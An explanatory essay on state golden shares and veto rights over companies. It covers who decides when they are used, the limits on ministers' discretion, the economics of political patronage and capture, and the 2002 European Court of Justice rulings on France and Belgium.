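# State veto shares: who decides, and the risk of political abuse

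## State veto shares and who decides when they are used

A golden share is a share, or a right written into a company's charter, that lets a government block certain company decisions regardless of how much of the company it owns. Golden shares first became common in Britain, where ministers call them special shares. Each is usually a single share with a token face value. The British government's share in Rolls-Royce, which makes the nuclear propulsion units for submarines, has a face value of £1.

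Each share of ordinary voting stock normally carries one vote, so an investor with a tenth of the shares has a tenth of the votes. Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State*, describes how the US government bought 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025 and became its largest single shareholder. Intel's other shareholders still have about nine votes for each one of the government's. With a golden share, however, the company needs the government's agreement to act on a short list of subjects, and no majority of the other shareholders can override a refusal. For this reason *One share, one vote?* (2005), an article by the economics consultancy Oxera, classes such rights as departures from the one-share-one-vote principle.

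The decisions covered by state veto shares vary. Under the articles of association (the internal rulebook) of Rolls-Royce (2022), the company needs the government's written consent to wind itself up, to sell a quarter or more of its nuclear business or of the whole group, or to change its rules on foreign shareholdings and the nationality of directors. The government may send someone to speak, but not vote, at shareholder meetings. Many British special shares covered less. According to a minister's written answer in Hansard (1996), the official record of the British parliament, the usual terms barred anyone from holding more than 15% of the company, and that cap could not be removed without the government's consent. The minister added that the shares gave the government no say in the daily running of the business. The cap was still a strong barrier to takeovers. After the golden shares that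 imposed it expired, buyers acquired all but one of Britain's twelve regional electricity companies within two years, according to *Golden Shares and New State Capitalism*, a briefing by the European Corporate Governance Institute (ECGI).

Governments began keeping these shares in the 1980s, when Margaret Thatcher's government was selling state companies and wanted some say over who owned them next. In 1985 the trade secretary, Norman Tebbit, told parliament that a special share in British Aerospace would protect its 15% limit on foreign holdings after the state had sold its stock (Hansard, 1985). Other European governments copied the idea, but ECGI counts 18 rulings on such arrangements by the European Union's top court between 2000 and 2013, and only two arrangements survived. Golden shares returned in 2025, when the British government took one in Royal Mail (Caixin Global, *With Golden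 Shares, Governments Rewrite the M&A Rulebook*, 2026) and the US government took one in the steelmaker US Steel.

Measuring state control by stock alone misses some of it. In *Government Control of Privatized Firms*, Bortolotti and Faccio (2008) studied both golden shares and the government's voting rights in 141 privatized companies in developed economies.

### Holder and decision-maker

The holder of a golden share is the legal person in whose name the right is held, such as a state, a ministry or a named official. The decision-maker is the person or body that in practice decides whether to use it. The two are often different, and public statements can blur the distinction. When a member of parliament asked in 1990 whether the trade secretary had recently used his powers over Rolls-Royce, the minister who replied said that "consent was given on behalf of the special shareholder" to a change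 in the company's articles (Hansard, 1990). The change made it easier for foreign investors to buy shares, and nobody had much reason to ask who had made the decision, though in a contested case that would be the main question.

It is less clear who holds the US Steel share. S&P Global reported that the company would issue it to the US government as part of the deal that let Nippon Steel of Japan buy the company in June 2025. In *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*, however, Trump (2025) wrote that he holds it. In the same letter he delegated its veto powers to William Kimmitt, an under secretary of commerce, but kept the final say. A company asking for consent would presumably go to Kimmitt.

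Decision-makers range from a single minister to a private foundation:

- **A minister acting under statute.** Two Belgian golden shares, in a pipeline company and the gas company Distrigaz, belonged to the Belgian state, but royal decrees gave their powers to the energy minister. The European Court of Justice's *Commission v Belgium* (2002) sets out the terms.
- **A cabinet.** Italy's Council of Ministers can block or attach conditions to deals in strategic industries under a 2012 decree-law, without owning any share in the companies. It used these "golden powers" to put conditions on the bank UniCredit's bid for its rival Banco BPM. Ministers from Forza Italia, one of the governing parties, put their doubts about the legal basis on record, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *UniCredit*.
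- **A regional premier on the company's board.** The premier of the German state of Lower Saxony sits on Volkswagen's supervisory board. The state has a blocking minority, meaning a voting stake large enough to defeat resolutions that need a supermajority. This is ordinary stock with a special law behind it, and it does much the same work as a golden share.
- **A committee of agencies.** The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign acquisitions for security risk. The White House's *Regarding the Proposed Acquisition of United States Steel Corporation* (2025), a presidential order, prohibited the Nippon Steel purchase unless the companies signed a national security agreement, a contract accepting the government's conditions, with the Treasury and any other appropriate CFIUS agencies.
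- **A foundation.** The Russian search company Yandex gave its golden share to a "Public Interest Foundation" in 2019. Outside observers see the foundation as a stand-in for the government, according to Hult (2025), in *With his 'golden share' in U.S. Steel, Trump turns to a mechanism*.
- **A head of state named in person.** US Steel's charter makes certain decisions depend on the written consent of "Donald J. Trump" or his designee while he is president, and of the Treasury and Commerce departments at any other time. Spotlight PA (2025), a Pennsylvania newsroom, quoted the clause along with a White House statement that the share belongs to "whoever the president is". The wording does not support that statement.

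The number of people who share the decision is a poor basis on its own for ranking these arrangements. A lone minister with a narrow statute and a three-week deadline may have less freedom than a committee with neither. The number does matter somewhat. In Italy, for example, the dissent in the cabinet came out because a coalition partner was in the room.

### What limits the decision-maker

A decision-maker's discretion, or freedom to choose, depends largely on published criteria, deadlines, written reasons and court review. The Belgian scheme had some version of all four, so it is a useful example of what each does.

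Published criteria limit the grounds for a refusal. The Belgian minister could oppose a transfer of major pipelines if he considered that it harmed the national interest in the energy sector. Saving head-office jobs was not a listed ground. Still, "national interest" is a broad term, and the decree left the minister to judge what it covered. The European Commission, which took Belgium to court, argued that the criteria were too loose to offer any real limit.

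Deadlines matter because government inaction can decide whether a deal goes through. Under prior approval, one of two basic designs, the company or the buyer must ask first, and the deal is blocked unless the state approves it. France used this design for large purchases of shares in the oil company Elf-Aquitaine, according to a press release from the European Court of Justice. Under the other design, later objection, the company may act without asking, and the deal goes through unless the state objects within a fixed time. In Belgium, which used this design, the minister had 21 days from notice to oppose a transfer of pipelines, and eight working days to annul a board decision after the government's representatives on the board had complained about it.

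The Rolls-Royce articles contain both designs. If the company wants to change the definitions in its articles, the government has 20 business days to say, reasonably and in good faith, that the change harms its rights. If it misses the deadline, the company may go ahead. The clause on selling the nuclear business has no time limit and no list of grounds for refusal. Under such a clause, a government can stop a sale without announcing a refusal. It can also keep the company waiting while it asks for something else, such as a promise about jobs or the location of a factory. The government is then using its veto to bargain, and there may be no formal veto to count.

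A decision-maker who gives written reasons is tied to one account of the facts, which opponents can check. If a minister cites a shortage of gas storage in March and the defence of local industry in June, people will notice the change. Belgium told the court that its minister had to give a formal statement of reasons for any use of the powers, and that a company could challenge the decision before the Conseil d'État, the country's highest administrative court.

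Court review gives the final judgement to someone who does not answer to the decision-maker. In the Italian bank case, a regional court in Lazio narrowed the cabinet's decision but left the power itself in place. It found for UniCredit on two conditions, one about the time limit attached to the bank's ratio of loans to deposits and one about its project finance portfolio, and upheld the rest, as Il Sole 24 Ore reported in *UniCredit, the Tar partially upholds the Golden Power appeal*. UniCredit then appealed to a higher court, according to Barbati (2025), in *UniCredit challenges Italy's golden power decree in court amid EU concerns*. In November 2025 the European Commission opened proceedings over the decree, which it thinks leaves room for unjustified interventions, as reported in Agence Europe's *Italy criticised for decree granting 'golden power' for bank takeovers*.

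These features work much better together than separately. A judge reviewing a refusal needs criteria to measure it against and reasons to examine, and a deadline guarantees that there will be a decision to review. Even together, they constrain motive only indirectly, because a minister with a bad reason can still look for a good one that fits the criteria, although the rules make one harder to find.

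### Political use, capture and policy choice

Political use of a veto means using it for electoral, party or personal ends rather than for the purpose that justified it. Capture means that a private interest, such as the company itself, a rival, a union or a large shareholder, controls its use. Suppose a government has a golden share in a gas network to protect energy supplies, and a foreign company wants to buy the network. If the minister blocks the sale because the buyer's owner funds the opposition, that is political use. If the minister blocks it because a domestic rival that wants to buy the network cheaply has persuaded the ministry, that is capture. If the minister blocks it out of a sincere belief that the buyer would cut supplies in a crisis, that is a policy choice, even if the belief turns out to be wrong.

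A veto can serve a private interest and an electoral one at the same time, as when a union that wants a plant kept open can also deliver votes. A veto's popularity does not show that it was abused. Elected ministers are supposed to care what voters want, and voters may well support a veto because it protects the gas supply.

Governments can define the purpose of the power very broadly, which makes any abuse harder to identify. If a statute lists employment among its aims, a minister who blocks a closure to save jobs is doing what the statute allows, even in an election year. Trump wrote in his letter to US Steel that American national security depends on the continued operation of the company and its various US plants. If so, keeping any US Steel plant open serves national security, and it is hard to describe a blocked closure that would count as misuse. According to Caixin Global, the terms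 of the deal also covered keeping the company's name, which goes beyond what people normally mean by security.

### A plant closure with two reasons

In a hypothetical case, a steelmaker wants to close a plant with 2,000 workers. One production line, which employs 150 of them, makes the only domestic steel plate suitable for submarine hulls. The governing party won the district by 600 votes, and the next election is five months away. The government holds a golden share that lets it veto plant closures, and it justified the share on national security grounds. The minister refuses consent to the closure, citing the need for submarine steel.

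The minister might have refused only because of the submarines, only because of the votes, because either reason was enough by itself, or because the two were enough only together. The refusal and the press release would look the same in all four cases.

A minister who is thinking about the election can hide that motive most easily, and without lying, when the security argument for refusal is strong. Suppose an observer starts out thinking it equally likely that the minister cares only about security or only about votes. If both kinds of minister would certainly have refused, the odds stay at one to one after the refusal. If the security case were weaker, a minister who cared only about security might have refused in just one such case out of five. If a minister who cared only about votes would still certainly have refused, the odds of an electoral motive would rise to five to one.

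It is also unclear what an observer should try to prove. A rule that condemns any electoral motive would catch nearly every elected politician, since few are indifferent to re-election. Asking whether the minister would have refused without that motive seems fairer, and it fits the definition of political use better, but it requires a judgement about something that never happened.

Outsiders have some indirect evidence. They can compare the scope of the veto with the stated reason. Protecting submarine steel seems to require one line and 150 workers, but the veto also keeps the other 1,850. The minister may reply that the line cannot run without the plant's furnaces, and may be right. Outsiders can also look at how the minister treated a similar plant in a safe district, if there is one. Timing is suggestive too, especially if the government drops its objection soon after the election, although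 the company chose when to announce the closure. I expect the mismatch in scope to be the most useful evidence, because it needs no second case for comparison.

Proof of a political motive usually has to come from inside the body that made the decision. A British case about council housing, not golden shares, shows how much evidence this can take. After the Conservatives nearly lost Westminster City Council in London in 1986, its leaders planned to sell council homes in eight marginal wards, expecting owner-occupiers to be more likely to vote Conservative. According to the House of Lords' judgment in *Magill v. Porter* (2001), their papers set targets for extra Conservative voters in each ward, adding up to 2,200. The city solicitor advised that the way to survive a court challenge was "to devise legitimate arguments". A barrister then warned that the council could not lawfully sell 250 homes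 a year in the marginal wards alone, so the leaders extended the sales to the whole city, at a level high enough to still produce 250 in the marginal wards. The final policy, seen without those papers, looked like a city-wide programme to increase home ownership.

Even with those papers as evidence, the judges disagreed. The Divisional Court held the council's leader, Shirley Porter, and her deputy liable for the losses. The Court of Appeal cleared them by two to one, reasoning that hoping for electoral advantage did not invalidate a decision that also had a proper purpose. The House of Lords reversed that in December 2001, more than fourteen years after the events. Lord Bingham called the policy "a deliberate, blatant and dishonest misuse of public power", and the two owed about £20 million, according to Mondaq's *The Westminster District Audit Case*. The case got that far because an auditor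 with statutory powers spent years going through the council's records, and because the plan was elaborate enough to need targets, memos and progress charts, which a minister would not need to stop one plant closing.

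## Why politicians use control over firms for jobs and patronage

Few political decisions are as well documented as Westminster's, so economists have mostly inferred political motives from patterns across many firms. They start with an assumption about what politicians want, work out how such a politician would use control over a firm, and check whether data on hundreds of banks or thousands of factories fit. The assumption usually comes from public choice theory, a branch of economics that treats politicians and officials as people with their own aims, such as winning the next election or rewarding supporters. The theory assumes only that people who look after their own interests in business also do so in office.

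### Stigler on who gets the benefit

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, applied this idea to regulation in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). He argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. Governments have the power to compel, which no company has. An industry can use that power to get cash, keep out new competitors, hold back substitutes (such as margarine, for butter producers) or fix prices. In return, the industry gives a political party votes and resources, such as campaign money or jobs for party workers.

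Voters could stop this, but most have little reason to find out about it. According to Stigler, US quotas on imported oil cost the country at least $5 billion a year, or roughly $25 per American. For most people, the time needed to read up on oil policy would have been worth more than that, and one vote would not have changed the policy. Each refiner had far more at stake. ProMarket (2021), an online magazine on economics and politics, explains that Stigler drew on the economist Mancur Olson's point that compact groups organise more easily than scattered consumers.

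Stigler's best evidence comes from state limits on the weight of trucks. Every US state had such limits in the early 1930s, and railways wanted them kept low. Texas and Louisiana allowed a payload of 14,000 pounds on trucks that served one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds on trucks that served two or more and therefore competed with trains. Across 48 states, limits were higher where farmers owned more trucks, where railways mostly carried freight over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks, and where roads were better. Stigler's evidence on occupational licences was much weaker, and over half of those estimates were not statistically significant.

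Economists now call this pattern capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article. A later critique in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises a less absolute version from Sam Peltzman, another economist in this tradition, in which rules that do some good overall can still favour large, established firms because those firms can best afford to comply.

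A golden share that caps every holding at 15% keeps out anyone who wants to take over the company, much as a licence keeps out rival truckers. The company's managers have a reason to like the cap because they might lose their jobs in a takeover. Stigler also noticed that regulation gives outsiders a say in an industry's decisions, and cited the closing of unprofitable railway lines as a notorious example. The workers and shopkeepers around a steel plant are such outsiders, and they are a small and concentrated enough group to organise.

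### The politician and the manager

In Stigler's theory, politicians mostly sell favours to firms. In *Politicians and Firms* (1994), Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny instead modelled a politician who wants the firm to provide jobs for supporters. They started from the fact that many state firms were badly overstaffed and that this was widely known. British governments, for example, kept loss-making coal mines open for years even though the relative efficiency of the pits was well understood. Politicians' desire for votes could explain this behaviour, while ignorance could not.

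Two people bargain in the model, a politician and a manager who acts for the private shareholders. The Treasury pays but has no say. The symbols are:

- $L$: excess employment, meaning workers the firm does not need. They produce nothing, and each earns a wage $w$.
- $B(L)$: the value of those jobs to the politician, in money.
- $\pi$: the firm's profit before it pays any excess workers.
- $\alpha$: the fraction of the firm's cash flow that belongs to the manager and private shareholders. The Treasury owns the rest.
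- $t$: the subsidy the firm receives.
- $T$: the net cost to the Treasury of the subsidy and the excess jobs together.
- $C(T)$: the political cost to the politician of getting $T$ out of the Treasury.
- $b$: a bribe from the manager to the politician, negative if the money goes the other way.

As a part-owner, the Treasury gets back some of any subsidy but also bears some of the excess wages. Its net cost is therefore

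$$T = \alpha t + (1-\alpha)wL.$$

The politician's payoff $U_p$ and the manager's payoff $U_m$ are

$$U_p = B(L) - C(T) + b$$

$$U_m = \alpha\pi + T - wL - b.$$

Shleifer and Vishny assume that $C(T)$ is generally smaller than $T$, because the politician is spending the public's money. A minister who grants a subsidy of 10 million might face an unpleasant week with the finance ministry, but he might pay only 4 million of his own money to avoid it.

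The model separates cash-flow rights, which determine who gets the profit, from control rights, which determine who sets employment. Ordinary shares bundle the two together, but they can come apart, which gives four kinds of firm:

| | Treasury gets most of the profit | Private owners get most of the profit |
|---|---|---|
| **Politician controls employment** | Traditional state firm | Regulated private firm |
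| **Manager controls employment** | State firm run on commercial lines | Ordinary private firm |

A private company whose government can veto plant closures belongs in the top right-hand cell, at least for that decision.

Suppose first that the two can pay each other freely. They then do best by making their combined payoff as large as possible and dividing it afterwards, which requires

$$B'(L) = w \quad\text{and}\quad C'(T) = 1.$$

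The prime marks the effect of one more unit. The firm adds workers until one more job is worth exactly its wage to the politician, and draws subsidies until one more dollar of subsidy costs the politician a dollar. Neither condition depends on who controls employment or on $\alpha$. Control affects only the size and direction of the bribe. This is a version of the Coase theorem, which holds that people who can bargain and pay each other without friction will reach the same outcome whoever starts with the legal right. The outcome is efficient only for the two parties who bargain, because the taxpayer has no part in the deal.

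Control starts to matter when such payments are difficult. Bribery is illegal in most countries, and no court will enforce a corrupt bargain. A politician who has taken money to allow job cuts can come back later and demand the jobs again. Shleifer and Vishny therefore also solve the model with no bribes at all. A politician who controls employment then pushes the firm until the private owners have nothing left:

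$$T = wL - \alpha\pi \quad\text{and}\quad B'(L) = wC'(T).$$

If the politician controls employment, the owners' profit pays for excess wages first, and the Treasury covers the rest. If the manager controls employment, the politician has to buy jobs with subsidies, and the manager can always refuse and keep $\alpha\pi$, a share $\alpha$ of the profit $\pi$. For any given $\alpha$, excess employment is lower when the manager has control.

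The result most relevant to golden shares is that if a politician controls employment and nobody pays bribes, excess employment rises as private owners take a larger fraction of the firm. In a state firm the politician has to find the money for unneeded workers in the public budget, which does him some political harm, whereas in a private firm he can make the shareholders pay. Shleifer and Vishny conclude that politicians with control prefer private owners, and they warn against selling state firms while keeping political control of them. Britain did this to a limited extent when it privatised firms but kept special shares in them, although most of those shares covered takeovers, not jobs.

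Shleifer and Vishny acknowledge a weakness in their model, that they assume what politicians want instead of deriving it from a theory of elections. The model also gives the politician more power than a golden share would. A politician who controls $L$ can order a firm to hire until its profit is gone. A government with a veto over closures can only keep things as they are, so the most it can cost the company is the money the closure would have saved.

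### Bargaining over one plant

Suppose that keeping a plant open costs a company 40 million a year and is worth 25 million a year to the politician who decides on the veto. He would then let the plant close in return for any other benefit worth more than 25 million to him. Suppose also, for now, that the plant matters to nobody else. All amounts below are yearly.

Without a veto, the company closes the plant. The politician could pay the company to keep it open, but the company would want at least 40 million and the plant is worth only 25 million to him. A Treasury subsidy might change this, since he would not be spending his own money. He would offer the full 40 million if he counted each Treasury dollar as less than 62.5 cents of his own, which would put the total below 25 million. Such a subsidy may be hard to give when the company is profitable, because voters dislike subsidies to rich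 shareholders. Shleifer and Vishny call this limit a "decency" constraint.

With a veto and no side deals, the politician blocks the plant's closure. He gains 25 million and the company loses 40 million, so together they are 15 million worse off than if the plant had closed.

Now let the company buy consent with an unrelated favour, such as bringing forward an investment in a district the governing party might lose. Assume that the favour is worth as much to the politician as it costs the company. He will accept anything above 25 million, and the company will pay anything below 40 million. Shleifer and Vishny use a standard bargaining rule under which the two split the gain equally. The gain here is 15 million, so each gets 7.5 million more than under a refusal, and the favour is worth

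$$\tfrac{1}{2}(40 + 25) = 32.5 \text{ million}.$$

| | Plant | Company | Politician | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No veto | Closes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Veto, no side deal | Stays open | −40 | +25 | −15 |
| Veto, company buys consent | Closes | −32.5 | +32.5 | 0 |

*Millions a year, compared with closing the plant without a veto.*

The plant closes in both the first and last cases, as the Coase argument predicts, but in the last case the company has paid 32.5 million and no refusal is on record.

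A politician can profit from the veto even if he does not care about the plant. If he places no value on it, he loses nothing by refusing to let it close, and the company still wants to save 40 million, so the same rule gives him a favour worth 20 million. If he values the plant at 60 million, it stays open with or without the veto, but the veto changes who pays. The company bears the whole 40 million if he has a veto, whereas without one he has to give the company something worth about 50 million to keep the plant open.

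A favour is usually worth less to a politician than the company spends on it. If he gets only 60 cents of value from each dollar, the company would have to spend almost 42 million to give him 25 million, and it would do better to keep the plant open. Laws against trading favours may therefore leave the politician's refusal in place, because they block the deal that would have ended it. The company also has to trust that a deal will last, since it may pay for consent this year and need it again next year from a different minister, who received nothing.

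### Evidence from banks and factories

Most of the statistical evidence comes from state banks, which keep detailed records of who borrowed what and when. Italy in the early 1990s was a promising case to study because state banks held much of the country's bank assets (58% in 1995) and political parties had a say in who ran them. Until 1993, a committee chose the banks' directors and managers, and the parties held seats on it in proportion to their strength in parliament.

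Sapienza (2004), in *The effects of government ownership on bank lending*, compared the interest rates that 85 Italian banks charged on credit lines between 1991 and 1995. If a company borrowed from both a state bank and a private bank in the same year, she compared the two rates. Otherwise, she matched the state bank's borrower with a private bank's borrower of similar size and the same industry, region and risk profile. Across 110,786 observations on 6,968 companies, and after adjusting for differences between the banks, she found that state banks charged 0.44 percentage points less than private banks.

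Cheap loans alone do not prove patronage, so Sapienza also identified the party of the chairperson at 36 state banks and compared it with voting in each borrower's province. Firms paid slightly lower interest rates where the chairperson's party was stronger. An increase of one standard deviation in the party's vote share was associated with a fall of two basis points. The difference between the province where the largest party was strongest, with 52% of the vote, and the one where it was weakest, with 7%, was nine basis points. Provincial votes are a crude measure of which borrowers have ties to a bank, so the true effect could be larger. Still, party strength as measured explains only a small part of the discount.

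Elections provide a sharper test because they change politicians' incentives on a known date. Dinc (2005), in *Politicians and banks*, followed 349 large banks in 36 countries from 1994 to 2000. He tested whether state banks changed their lending in national election years by more than private banks in the same country. Looking at changes within each bank removes permanent differences, such as state banks being less efficient, and the comparison with private banks accounts for economic conditions that affected both.

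In the 19 emerging markets, state banks' lending rose in election years, relative to private banks, by about 11% of a state bank's total loans. Dinc found no such effect in the years just before and after elections. Part of the gap came from private banks, whose loan growth slowed by about 3% of assets in election years in his main estimates, while that of state banks rose by about 2.4%. The result was weaker in two of his alternative samples.

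Dinc found no election effect in the 17 developed economies, where most of the golden shares described so far were created. This is only partly reassuring, because many state banks in those countries belonged to local or regional governments, whose leaders would care more about their own elections than about national ones. The study also has some bearing on minority stakes, because Dinc counted a bank as government-owned if the state controlled at least 20% of it, but he did not estimate the effect of minority stakes separately from that of majority stakes.

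In *The Real Effects of Government-Owned Banks*, Carvalho (2014) connected government bank lending before elections to changes in where private companies in Brazil employed people. The data covered every manufacturer in the country with at least 50 employees, more than 13,000 in all, between 1995 and 2005. The national development bank, BNDES, helped finance about 30% of manufacturing investment, and Brazil's president could dismiss its chief executive at will. Carvalho compared employment in other states with employment in states where a governor allied with the president faced a close re-election race.

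Firms that could get large BNDES loans hired more in those states just before the vote, and they borrowed more from the bank for projects there at the same time. Firms that could not get such loans showed no similar rise. The new jobs lasted, but companies with plants in several states offset them by growing more slowly elsewhere after the election. Carvalho estimated that the jobs moved in this way equalled 18% to 36% of all the jobs the sampled firms created.

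The Brazilian case looks most like the bargain in the model. Private managers controlled employment, and politicians paid the firms for jobs. A loan suits this bargain because the firm gets cheap credit immediately and does not have to trust a promise of tax relief that a later government could cancel.

French politicians seem to have got similar help without paying for it. *The Cost of Political Connections* (Schoar, 2018) summarises a study by Schoar, Marianne Bertrand, Francis Kramarz and David Thesmar of publicly traded French companies from 1987 to 2002. About 11% of the chief executives were former civil servants, and this group ran companies with more than 60% of publicly traded assets. In election years, companies with politically connected chief executives added jobs faster than others, opened more plants and closed fewer, especially in cities with close contests. The differences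 remained after the economists allowed for company size and former state ownership.

The French companies did not receive significantly larger local subsidies or tax breaks in return, and the favours crossed party lines. Schoar argues that chief executives were using their shareholders' money to improve their own standing among the political elite. Mayors with more political clout got more help, which fits that account. The mayors had no veto over closures, so politicians can apparently influence such decisions without formal powers.

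In *Connecting to Power*, Akcigit, Baslandze and Lotti (2023) found that market leaders were much more likely than other firms to have political connections and much less likely to innovate. Connected firms survived longer and increased their employment and revenue, but not their productivity. Across the economy, the gains to connected firms did not make up for the losses from slower growth and from workers and capital staying where they were. A minister who counts jobs at a connected firm would see its success but not the jobs that other firms never created.

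### When state control corrects a market failure

Economists in an older tradition hold that state control exists to correct market failures, where private decisions leave out costs or benefits to other people. For example, a company that closes a plant to save money may not consider the suppliers that go under, the workers who never find similar jobs, or the navy that loses its only source of a particular steel.

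If closing the plant that costs 40 million a year to keep open would do 50 million of harm to people outside the company, keeping it open is worth 10 million to the country. A veto without side deals then produces the right result, even if the politician only wants the votes. If the company buys his consent to the closure for 32.5 million, both gain and the country is 10 million worse off. Shleifer and Vishny, by contrast, argue that bribes from managers can reduce the damage from political control, because in their model the extra workers produce nothing and one politician's gain in votes is another's loss. They also note that $B$ could stand for something socially good, such as lower pollution. The harm done by a side deal therefore depends on whether the veto was protecting something of value to society.

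Sapienza's data allow a partial test of the market-failure view, under which state banks should mainly help firms that private banks turn away. But state banks also gave discounts to firms with plenty of unused private credit, and gave the largest companies about 55 basis points off, against 41 for the smallest. Firms in the poorer south saved about 75 basis points, against 44 in the north. That could be regional development policy or patronage, since both were concentrated there. Where few banks competed, state banks raised their rates less than private banks did, which counts in their favour.

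Stronger support for intervention comes from Brazil, where Carvalho also found loans following elections. Joaquim, Netto and Ornelas (2025) studied an unexpected expansion of lending by the government's commercial banks, intended to weaken the dominance of a few large banks. Private banks cut their interest rates, particularly for smaller firms, and employment grew at a relatively low cost per job. Defaults on government bank loans also rose. An earlier version of the study, *Government Banks and Interventions in Credit Markets*, had reported only a small rise in employment at individual firms and larger effects across regions, so the estimated benefit depends considerably on whether it is measured by firm or by region.

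These findings are compatible with Carvalho's, because a state bank can put useful pressure on private lenders in most years and still steer loans towards an ally's state before a close vote.

### What carries over to golden shares

Almost all of this evidence concerns ownership, credit or personal connections. Golden shares are few, their terms differ, and companies rarely announce plans they dropped because they expected a refusal. Researchers cannot estimate an average effect like Dinc's or Carvalho's from individual disputes over plants, such as those at US Steel's Granite City works and at Volkswagen.

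The motive should be much the same with a veto share, since a job in a marginal district is worth the same to a minister whether he protects it with a loan or a veto. But the state's share of the cost depends on how much of the company it owns. If it owned 40% of the company in the example, the Treasury would bear 16 million of the 40 million cost of keeping the plant open, through lower dividends or a less valuable stake. With a 9.9% holding, the size of the stake the US government bought in Intel, the Treasury would bear about 4 million. With a golden share that has a face value of £1 and no claim on profits, it would bear almost nothing, so it would have little reason to object.

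A golden share gives politicians a narrower range of favours than a state bank does. State banks can offer money for new factories, and Brazilian firms seem to have accepted it willingly. A veto over closures protects only existing jobs, and the company has good reason to complain. The closest parallel is the lower rate of plant closures at politically connected French companies in election years. If golden shares work in a similar way, the most likely sign would be closures delayed from the months before an election to the months after it. A company that expects trouble may delay a closure without ever asking for consent.

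The French study also suggests that a golden share would make the most difference at a company whose managers would otherwise refuse to do favours for politicians. A formal veto adds little if the chief executive already does them.

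## The European Court of Justice on ministers' discretion: France and Belgium in 2002

Economists have little data on how politicians use golden shares, but judges have often had to decide how much freedom a minister may have in using one. The test EU judges apply took shape on 4 June 2002, when the European Court of Justice ruled on cases against France and Belgium. The French government lost its veto over large purchases of shares in the oil company Elf-Aquitaine, while the Belgian government kept its vetoes over a pipeline company and the gas company Distrigaz. In both cases the European Commission, which enforces EU law, challenged the wording of a decree and not a particular use of the veto.

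### Why equal treatment is not enough

The EU treaties prohibit restrictions on the movement of capital between member states, and between member states and other countries. Buying shares counts as a movement of capital, including when the buyer wants a stake large enough to influence how the company is run.

A rule that caps only foreign holdings plainly breaks this prohibition. Portugal had such a rule for some privatised companies, and the judges rejected it on the same day, according to a European Court of Justice press release. France argued that its rule was different because French buyers also needed the minister's approval. The court rejected that defence in *Commission v France* (2002). It held that the prohibition "goes beyond the mere elimination of unequal treatment", and that a rule that is the same for everyone can still "dissuade investors in other Member States from investing".

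Suppose an Italian energy company wants to buy 9% of Elf now and reach 25% later. It can buy the first stake freely, but it will need the minister's approval to go above 10% and again to go above 20%, and it cannot know what he will require. The 9% is therefore worth less to the company, which may decide not to buy. A French buyer would have the same problem, but the rule may still deter the Italian one. For the Court, it was enough that the rule was liable to deter investors, without proof that it had actually deterred any.

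This definition of a restriction is broad enough to cover nearly every golden share, so most cases depend on whether the government can justify it. The government may rely on public policy or public security, which the treaty mentions, or on what the Court calls overriding requirements of the general interest. Another treaty article leaves systems of property ownership to each member state, but the Court held that it does not excuse the privileges a government keeps in a company it has sold.

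### The French minister and Elf-Aquitaine

Under a decree of December 1993, investors needed the economy minister's approval before their stake in Elf could pass a tenth, a fifth or a third of the capital or votes. They needed fresh approval if they came under new control or began acting together with someone else. The state could also oppose the sale of majority stakes in four subsidiaries, including Elf-Gabon and Elf-Congo, or the use of those stakes as security for a loan. The decree's only stated purpose was to protect the "national interest".

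The French government defended this as protection against an oil crisis. France had no significant oil reserves, and in an emergency it planned to requisition Elf's crude oil abroad. It argued that it could do this only if the company's central management stayed in France.

The judges accepted that securing oil supplies in a crisis was a legitimate aim, but objected that the decree did not limit the minister to it. Investors had "no indication whatever as to the specific, objective circumstances" in which he would approve or refuse a purchase. The decree would have allowed him to refuse a buyer who might divert oil in a crisis, but also one who might move head-office jobs out of Paris. In a note to the Commission in April 1999, French officials had given both kinds of reason, citing Elf's oil reserves but also the importance of keeping its decision-making in France and the fear of a takeover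 from outside the European Community.

Two months earlier, France had offered to require approval only for purchases that "might threaten to disrupt France's supplies of petroleum products". The Commission thought this inadequate and went to court, and the judges ruled on the unamended decree. The new wording would probably have met much of their objection, although buyers would still have had to seek approval before buying.

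The court also struck down France's veto over the subsidiaries. It held that the veto went too far because no condition limited the minister's discretion in using it. The court reached this conclusion even though the veto covered only a short list of named assets and let the minister object only after a decision was made, which is usually the milder design.

### The Belgian procedure, step by step

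The Belgian decrees covered pipelines and, at Distrigaz, strategic assets such as gas storage. A company that wanted to sell these assets, pledge them as security or change their use had to notify the energy minister beforehand. Belgium told the Court that the notice did not suspend the transaction and served only to keep the authorities informed.

The minister's 21 days started when he received the notice, and if he let them pass, he lost the right to object.

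Board decisions followed a separate procedure. Two representatives of the federal government sat on each company's board without a vote. If they thought a decision went against the country's energy policy guidelines, they had four working days to ask the minister to annul it. Their request suspended the decision, and the minister then had eight working days to act. A board decision could therefore be in doubt for at most 12 working days, provided the company had properly invited the representatives to the meeting. Otherwise, the four days began only when they found out about the decision.

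The minister had to give formal reasons for an objection, setting out the facts and the law he relied on. If the company challenged the objection, the Conseil d'État could suspend or annul it. The Belgian government said this procedure was cheap and offered emergency relief, while the Commission thought it was too slow and costly to be adequate.

The European Court of Justice relied on Belgium's own account that the minister had to give reasons and that courts could review his decisions, noting that the Commission had not contradicted it. The articles of the decrees reproduced in the judgment contain no duty to give reasons, so the duty presumably came from general Belgian administrative law. The judges also had no example of the procedure in use. Belgium had told the Commission in 1998 that the minister had never used his powers. The judgment is good evidence of how to write a defensible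 veto, but not of how a Belgian minister would have behaved shortly before an election.

### How much the wording differed

The judges upheld the Belgian shares for several reasons. Companies could make their own decisions unless the minister stepped in, which showed "respect for the decision-making autonomy of the undertaking concerned". The minister had to act within strict time limits, his power covered only strategic assets and related management decisions, and he could use it only if energy policy objectives were under threat. The judges therefore concluded that the scheme rested on "objective criteria which are subject to judicial review".

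The Commission had argued that a veto cannot supply gas. It suggested that Belgium instead encourage long-term supply contracts, license gas companies or write precise standards for them. The judges were not convinced that planning or licensing would allow a quick response in an emergency, and they thought detailed standards might restrict companies more than an occasional veto would.

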